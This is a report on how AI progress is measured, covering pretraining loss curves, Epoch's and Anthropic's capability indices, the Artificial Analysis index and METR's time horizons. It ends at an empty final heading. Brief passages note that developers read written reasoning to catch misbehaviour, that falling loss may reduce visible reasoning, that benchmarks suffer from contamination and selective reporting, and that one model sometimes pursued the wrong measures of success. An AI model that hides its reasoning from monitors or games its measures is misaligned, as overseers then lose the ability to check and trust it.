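One explanation is that OpenAI's pretraining had fallen behind and then caught up. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, the company finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra followed five to six months later, which is long enough for another of the largest training runs,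 since outsiders think these take three to four months. gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying pace than either line. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, which is more than twice the slow rate and about a third of the fast one. The explanation also implies that loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of improvements, so the next few models will be a good test of it.

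Plotting loss by release date exaggerates the flat part of the curve. GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of 0.904, and o3 has 0.902, probably because OpenAI built all three on the same base model or on very similar ones. The reasoning models o1 and o3 came out later, but they add little information about the progress of pretraining at the time. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would help show how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

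### Whether the bend is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it used little held-out data. A small test set makes it less certain that the result would hold on other text. It affects comparisons between OpenAI's models less, because they all predicted the same code and an unusually hard file would raise every model's loss.

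Pretraining loss per token is hard to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. A larger vocabulary tends to contain longer tokens, so the same text becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict. OpenAI, for example, used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but switched to o200k for GPT-4o. This increased the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000.

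It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the switch. If o200k cuts the test code into 2.5% fewer tokens, a model that compressed the code as well as before would have a loss of 0.923 instead of 0.900, which would cancel out a year of progress at the earlier rate. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the real improvement before 2026 would have been faster than 0.022 a year, and the acceleration would have been less than sevenfold.

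A change of tokenizer is much less likely to explain the fall in 2026 itself. To lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761 without better predictions, OpenAI would have needed a tokenizer that split the same code into 19% more tokens, but a larger vocabulary produces fewer. Changes in training data are harder to rule out. If OpenAI trained its recent models on more of its own code, they would have learned its function names and conventions, making the held-out files easier to predict. Publishing losses per character instead of per token, on several kinds of text, would address both problems.

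### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's values in December 2026. 机器之心 lists a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus a year later, and 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, the last of which came out in February 2025. The 2026 values were 0.250 for Mythos Preview and Fable 5, 0.248 for Fable 5.1, 0.243 for Opus 5.5 and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Three unreleased models from August, September and November reached 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

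Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Claude's figures therefore do not show that it predicts text better than GPT-6.2 Astra, which has a loss of 0.761. The unit alone can make a large difference. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.90 per token equals 0.225 per character for the same model and text.

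Anthropic's progress also accelerated less than OpenAI's. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.042 in the somewhat shorter time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. The pace therefore less than doubled, whereas METR found a sevenfold acceleration for OpenAI. Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, by 0.013 in three months, but three models are too few to establish a trend. That Anthropic's released models show no sharp acceleration is moderate evidence for gw's view that OpenAI's had causes particular to OpenAI. If AI tools had suddenly made pretraining research several times as productive everywhere, Anthropic's progress should have accelerated sharply as well.

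### Loss compared with capability scores

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, so it does not reflect what a model gains from that stage. Kaplan tested how much this matters by comparing losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The table lists some of the values that 机器之心 reports. Losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

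| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| **Anthropic** | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
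| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, so 22 points equals more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out eight months earlier and has the same loss.

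GPT-4.5 is a more serious problem for the measure. Its loss is clearly lower than o3's, but it scores 12 points less, so loss does not even rank the two models correctly by capability. The same is true with Epoch's public version of the index, which scores o3 slightly lower than Anthropic's version does, at 147.06 (90% interval 145.34 to 148.51), but still far above GPT-4.5's 137. Anthropic's internal model from August also has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 and scores 1.6 points lower, but that gap could be noise.

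Pretraining still seems to matter a lot. GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o both answer without the long reasoning that o1 and o3 use, and GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scores 10 points higher. Over longer periods, loss and capability have improved together at both companies. But reinforcement learning also expanded over the same period, so the table cannot show how much of the 39-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 came from better pretraining. Separating the two effects would require applying the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses.

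Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve the problem. That stage trains a model to give good answers rather than to predict text, so a model can become more useful while getting worse at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit, partly because developers could easily alter it.

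Loss may also track how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which a general capability score does not isolate. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks this way as loss falls, a finding that Kaplan acknowledges, according to 机器之心. Developers read the written reasoning to check for misbehaviour, so a large fall in loss could be a sign that a model has less need to reason where they can see it.

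## Capability indices built from many benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to saturate as MMLU did, usually within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues placed FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, among the most difficult tests in their data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on it within a year. Hard tests also fail to distinguish between weak models. The first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

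A capability index combines many tests, so that newer ones can still measure progress after older ones saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) estimates each test's difficulty from the results. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a small set of tests that its publisher chooses and weights.

### Linking tests through shared models

Two models that have no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 70% on GSM8K, a grade-school mathematics test, but has no score on a harder test, a mock version of the AIME competition. GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock AIME but has no GSM8K score. GPT-4o mini has scores on both, with 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME. It beat Llama 2 70B on the easier test and fell far short of GPT-5 on the harder one, so GPT-5 is very probably the strongest of the three. With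 hundreds of such overlaps, a statistical model can also estimate the size of the gaps between models.

The method comes from item response theory (IRT), which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. IRT normally uses pass or fail results for each question. Epoch treats a whole benchmark as one question and uses the average score, because many benchmarks have no published results for individual questions.

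The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores come from Epoch's own tests, benchmark creators and AI developers. Epoch needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out ratings from head-to-head votes.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

The formula is the S-curve from educational testing again:

$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha(C - D)) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(C - D)}}$$

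C is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model with C equal to D should score 50%. The slope α is steep for a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard and shallow for one that mixes easy and hard questions.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, so the predicted score is σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37), or 59%, on WeirdML and σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97), or 72%, on ARC-AGI.

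| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula, since the ECI distance between scores of 20% and 80% is always 2 ln 4 ÷ α, or about 2.77 ÷ α. ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML for comparing two models near ECI 145, but it saturates much sooner. Between ECI 170 and 180, the expected score rises only from 99.4% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI, compared with 88% to 94% on WeirdML.

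### Estimating everything at once

Epoch can't observe C, D or α directly. A score of 60% might come from a strong model on a hard test or from a weak model on an easy one. Epoch therefore estimates the values for all models and benchmarks together. A program tries combinations of values, calculates the scores each combination implies, and favours combinations that come close to the real scores. The program doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so the index rises over time only if newer models do better on the tests.

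The program also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If the typical error on a test is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, the formula reduces it to 6 points for a model that should score 90%, because scores near 100% have less room to vary. Noisier benchmarks have less influence on the result.

The method is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each model. Epoch publishes the average as the ECI, along with a 90% credible interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical assumptions hold, the true value has a 90% chance of lying in that interval. The interval does not account for sources of error missing from the formula, such as leaked questions that raise a model's scores on several tests at once.

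Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Scores outside that range are weak evidence of how strong a model is, but Epoch keeps them for models that qualify. A new model that scored over 90% on nearly every benchmark would therefore have no ECI until someone tested it on harder ones.

### What 130 and 150 mean

The formula uses only the difference between C and D. If Epoch added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty, all the predicted scores would stay the same. They would also stay the same if it doubled all the capabilities and difficulties and halved the slopes. Benchmark results therefore determine neither the zero of the scale nor the size of a point, and Epoch fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

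$$\text{ECI} = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}$$

On Ho and colleagues' raw scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, o3 scores 2.51 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula converts o3's score to 146.7, close to the 147.06 that Epoch now publishes.

Percentage differences between scores on Epoch's index don't measure how much more capable one model is than another, because the scale's reference points are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, a 15% difference, but could equally have set them to 30 and 50, a 67% difference. On a particular test, a 20-point gap multiplies the odds (the expected score divided by the shortfall from 100%) by e^(20α), which is about 5 on WeirdML and 67 on ARC-AGI. This does not establish whether 20 points represent the same amount of capability at every level.

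Every other model's credible interval describes its position relative to the two anchor models. The anchors have no interval of their own, but this does not mean that Epoch knows their capability exactly.

A model's score can change even if nobody tests it again, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results. New results can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty, and therefore the estimated capability of every model tested on it. When the index had 39 benchmarks, o3 scored about 144.2, which is below its entire current interval. New data and probably a change in the fitting method have since raised its score by almost 3 points, about as much as the frontier has recently gained in two to three months. Anyone tracking a trend should therefore take all the values from one edition of the index.

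Epoch also says it may revisit the anchors. This would change every score by the same linear rule, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps would stay the same, but a score of 150 would represent a different level of capability than before.

### How well the method works

Ho and colleagues fitted an earlier form of the method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then compared the scores the formula implied with the real ones. The average R² (1 is a perfect match) was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 0.71 on those with more than 25. A single number per model therefore accounts for most of the differences in scores, though some developers' models are consistently better at one kind of task than another.

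Their estimates depended little on the choice of benchmarks. When they repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, the yearly gain of the leading models mostly stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The score also predicted METR's estimates of how long a task each model can complete, which were not among its inputs, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62.

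The shape of the curve has weaker support. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-curve did, so Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve mainly because it seemed natural and simple.

They also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, and about 30 benchmarks that became harder at a constant pace. Each model was scored on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The program estimated capabilities from these scores alone and fitted two connected lines to the estimates for the leading models. It reported an acceleration if the second line was sufficiently steeper than the first.

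With moderate noise, the method raised an alarm two to three months after the acceleration began. Detection took 4.1 times as long when noise rose from half the normal level to four times the normal level. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had accelerated, and in up to 54% under the worst conditions. If a real acceleration had a one-in-five chance of occurring in some period and the method never missed one, a 38% false alarm rate would mean that an alarm was right only about 40% of the time. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

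The simulated scores were also easier to analyse than real ones, because the simulation generated them with the program's own formula. Real models can improve at coding without improving at other tasks, and real benchmark questions can leak into training data.

### An average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, takes a more direct approach. It runs each model on a fixed set of tests and calculates a weighted average. Version 5 of its Intelligence Index came out in October 2026, and a small update to the grading, version 5.0.1, followed in November. The Artificial Analysis methodology lists nine tests:

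| Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produce files for business projects that last several weeks | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out workflows across business applications | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real code so that its maintainers would accept it | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete technical tasks through a command line | 10% |
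| Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific research tasks in the same way | 15% |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research problems in physics | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Answer factual questions without making things up | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Answer expert questions from many subjects | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second. When version 5 of the index came out, a few weeks before either model was released, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. The index does not account for cost. At its highest effort setting, Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for an average task.

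Since one company runs all the tests with the same settings, this index has none of the gaps in Epoch's data. Each benchmark's contribution is also easy to calculate. A gain of 10 percentage points on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the total, and the same gain on GDP.pdf adds 0.5. This three-to-one weighting doesn't follow from any fact about AI, but readers can inspect it. Epoch sets no weights by hand, but its selection of benchmarks has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two halves of equal difficulty would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same.

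AI judges grade AA-Briefcase partly by comparing pairs of submissions. The comparisons produce an Elo rating, as in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts to a score with (Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000. A lead of 200 Elo points therefore adds 10 percentage points on the test and 1.5 points on the index. The judges are a mix of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit favouritism.

A fixed average doesn't adjust for difficulty, so replacing easy tests with hard ones lowers every model's score. Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. A week later, Artificial Analysis replaced several tests and dropped one that had saturated, and the model's score became 60. It was 62 in the results of 1 September, after a change of grading models, and 50 later that month, after two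 more rounds of changes.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not directly comparable. Fable 5.1 clearly improved on Fable 5, scoring 66 to its 62 on the same version. But comparing Fable 5's 64.9 in June with Fable 5.2's 65 in November, across versions, would suggest that Anthropic had made no progress in five months. In the ECI, a harder test gets a higher D, so adding it need not lower any model's score. Artificial Analysis evidently saw the problem, because it launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 that puts models from different periods on one continuous scale. The Intelligence Index remains more useful for choosing between current models.

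### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic calculates AECI from both public and internal benchmarks, so it can score unreleased models and write new tests when the old ones become too easy for its models.

AECI also sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but its values for other models can differ from Epoch's, as o3's does. The shared anchors give the two scales the same reference point and unit, but a model's score still depends on which tests each index uses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying where photographs were taken. If Anthropic's internal tests include a lot of coding and little photo location, AECI will place Claude models higher relative to their rivals than Epoch does.

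Outsiders cannot check this because they have neither the internal tests nor the results. Anthropic may also tune its models, deliberately or not, towards the tasks its own staff chose to measure. Epoch is more independent and owns the ECI, but Google DeepMind, whose models Epoch ranks, funded the paper behind the index, and some DeepMind researchers helped to write it.

AECI is better suited to comparing Anthropic's models with one another, but the conclusions can still depend on small choices. In April 2026 Anthropic measured how much its progress had accelerated with Claude Mythos Preview. If the new trend began with Opus 4.5, growth had risen from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9-fold. If it began with Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, growth had risen from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3-fold. The higher estimate depended almost entirely on one strong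 model, which is weak evidence of a lasting change in pace, and Opus 4.7 then returned to the old trend.

### Problems in the results themselves

Sparse data limit the ECI. With 39 benchmarks and 147 models, Epoch had 1,123 of 5,733 possible scores, or about a fifth. When a model has only four or five usable scores, one odd result can make a large difference. Results from before 2023 are especially scarce. When Ho and colleagues included them, the estimated yearly gain fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units. Progress may really have been slower in those years, but with so few scores it is hard to tell. It is also hard to estimate how difficult a new benchmark is until some models do well on it, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks.

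Contamination and narrow training raise scores on some tests more than others. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a small open model, got 84% on GSM8K in Epoch AI's data, slightly more than Gemini 1.5 Flash with 82%. But its ECI was 113.6, more than 8 points below Gemini's, because the index also includes the other tests each model took. Using many benchmarks dilutes the effect of one inflated score, but it does not help much if a developer has trained for most of them. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for benchmarks more aggressively, so its index may understate how far behind those models are.

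Private questions are a better defence, and 60% of the Artificial Analysis index now relies on private tests or answers. With version 5 of the index, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. This is only moderate evidence that open-weight models had been tuned to public tests, because the new tests also cover different and harder work.

Test set-ups also differ. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on the mock AIME when it answered directly and 78% when Epoch let it reason first, and its ECI rose from 138.1 to 142.5. Developers usually choose the set-up that gives higher scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for instance, reports each model's score at its highest available effort. A developer's report and an independent leaderboard may therefore give scores for the same model under quite different conditions.

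Safety filters also complicate scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's filters blocked some of the prompts testers sent to Claude Fable 5, and that testers could either count these as failures or send them to the older Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis sent them to Opus 4.8, which happened in about 8% of tasks, so its score for Fable 5 partly measures Opus 4.8's performance. Counting those tasks as failures would have measured what a user without the fallback gets, but it would have understated what Fable 5 can do.

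Developers can also leave out results that make them look bad. Epoch guards against this mainly by running tests itself and collecting results from leaderboards that publish every outcome. Ho and colleagues checked for this bias by estimating capabilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that leading developers had quoted in public and once from ten that they had not. The estimates from the quoted benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference could be chance. With so few benchmarks, though, the test would probably have missed a moderate bias.

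Errors in a test's answer key create a false ceiling on scores, as in MMLU. If a test with ARC-AGI's difficulty and slope had a ceiling of 93%, the ECI formula would give every model that reached it a capability of about 158, however strong the model. Faulty grading can have a similar effect. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis stopped programs in its SciCode test after 60 seconds, so correct but slow code counted as wrong. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. It also revised questions that were ambiguous or contained errors when it updated AA-Omniscience for version 5.

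## The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks that a model completes at least half the time. It is measured in familiar units, unlike Epoch's index, whose points have no meaning outside the index. On METR's figures from January 2026, GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes, while that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was more than five hours.

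### From human times to a time horizon

METR uses tasks that a program can score, such as fixing a bug. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to attempt most of these tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with much the same instructions and tools. METR scores the agent on whether it succeeds, not on how fast it works.

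The next step is to fit a curve that shows how the model's success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's formula, with p for the probability of success and t for the human time:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

This is the S-curve from educational testing, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and β is how much it drops each time the task doubles in length. For each model, METR chooses the α and β that best fit its successes and failures, giving less weight to tasks that have many near-duplicates. At p = 50% the left side is zero, and at 80% it is ln 4, so the two horizons are

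$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta} \qquad\qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha - \ln 4)/\beta}$$

Suppose an invented model succeeds in 90% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 25% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. The log odds are ln 9 = 2.20 and ln ⅓ = −1.10. They fall by 3.30 over six doublings, so β is 0.549, and the 15-minute result then makes α 4.34. The 50% horizon is 2^(4.34/0.549), or about 240 minutes. The fitted curve also covers lengths that nobody tested:

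| Task length | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 1 hour | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 64 hours | 1 to 9 | 10% |

This model's 80% horizon is only 42 minutes, because its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Real models have a similar gap between their 50% and 80% horizons. GPT-5's first published horizons were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The invented model's 99% horizon would be 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

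At its 50% horizon, a model can consistently complete some tasks and consistently fail others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 ranged from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven were machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. Some examples:

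| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Work out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and write the script |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast |

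The human timings came from more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate. METR (2025) suggested that length predicts success so well because agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than carrying out any single one.

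In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the task set, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR also switched to different testing software, which made little difference. It re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of its 33 models, so the full-period figure for the new version still uses old estimates for models from before 2023.

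| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 165 days means 4.6-fold growth a year, and one of 131 days means 6.9-fold growth. Much of that difference comes from the change in tasks. On the new set, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

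In both versions, though, the horizon has grown faster since 2024 than over the whole period. Epoch AI also classes the logarithm of the time horizon as accelerating. This is fairly good evidence that the growth of horizons on such tasks has sped up, but weaker evidence for any particular doubling time.

### What a two-hour horizon means

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. METR itself warns against several such readings. A two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work on its own for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Combining many small tasks does not make a longer one either, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks.

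An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do a full day of someone's job. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with longer or shorter horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The human times also depend on who was timed. The people timed were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, most of them from highly ranked universities, but they were new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. If that ratio held generally, someone who knew the project would finish a two-hour task on METR's scale in 7 to 24 minutes. METR therefore suggests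 thinking of its two-hour tasks as what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours.

METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. At a given length, models did worse on messier tasks, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy ones. Even the messier tasks had automatic scoring, though, and in later work METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it judged their output as a whole.

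In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) found that, at 80% success, the horizons that METR's trend implied were 33 times those OpenAI reported for internal work and 41 times Google's.

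Those ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam's METR figures are extrapolated from scores on Epoch's index. If the companies count the time of employees who know the code, familiarity alone could also account for a factor of 5 to 18, though not for the whole gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, it will be a more serious problem for forecasts than a constant gap, which only delays the date at which AI reaches a given level.

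### Errors in the human times

METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. For the other tasks, the time depends on who attempted them and is based only on successful attempts. In the original paper, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates how much these uncertainties affect the results. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variant, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor moves the whole line up or down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope.

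An error that grows with task length would change the chart's slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, its recorded times for those tasks are too short, and recent progress has been faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption in METR's formula that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They let the data determine the relationship instead, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their version also predicted results not used to fit it more accurately than METR's formula did. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but this does not establish that capability has too.

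Another complaint is that the measure is too noisy to separate models that obviously differ. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months apart but have confidence intervals that overlap substantially. The overlap somewhat exaggerates the problem. METR's intervals account for the chance that a different set of tasks would have produced a different result, but a set that is easier for one model tends to be easier for the other too, so a direct comparison is more precise than the two intervals suggest. The complaint is much stronger for the models of 2026, because few of METR's tasks were difficult for them.

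### Running out of long tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, METR needs tasks that the model can complete and plenty that it can't. By February 2026, METR had few tasks left that were hard enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR, reports that the task set had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least sometimes. With so few failures, slightly different curves can fit the results almost equally well but cross 50% many hours apart, so the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she expected more than 100 hours, if it could still be measured.

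In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to what the model could do. It did see the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in a more open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success.

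Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they require many hours of human work. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so a single 100-hour task takes about 400 hours of skilled work. All the hours that went into the original paper would be enough for about six such tasks, and failed attempts add more hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the times for the other 26, so the human times are least certain for the tasks now needed to measure the best models.

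Cotra also doubts that time horizons still work as a measure for tasks lasting several weeks. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long software project divides fairly well into parts, and a year-long one nearly always does. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size, and there would be little practical difference between a 100-hour horizon and a 1,000-hour one. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly could take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to complete it, because that excludes the time saved by working in parallel.

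METR's evaluations have come to depend more on information from developers. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. It also ran a few tests of its own, including Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used that test and Anthropic's information to conclude that the model was substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more of the company's internal evidence.

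### The November 2026 update

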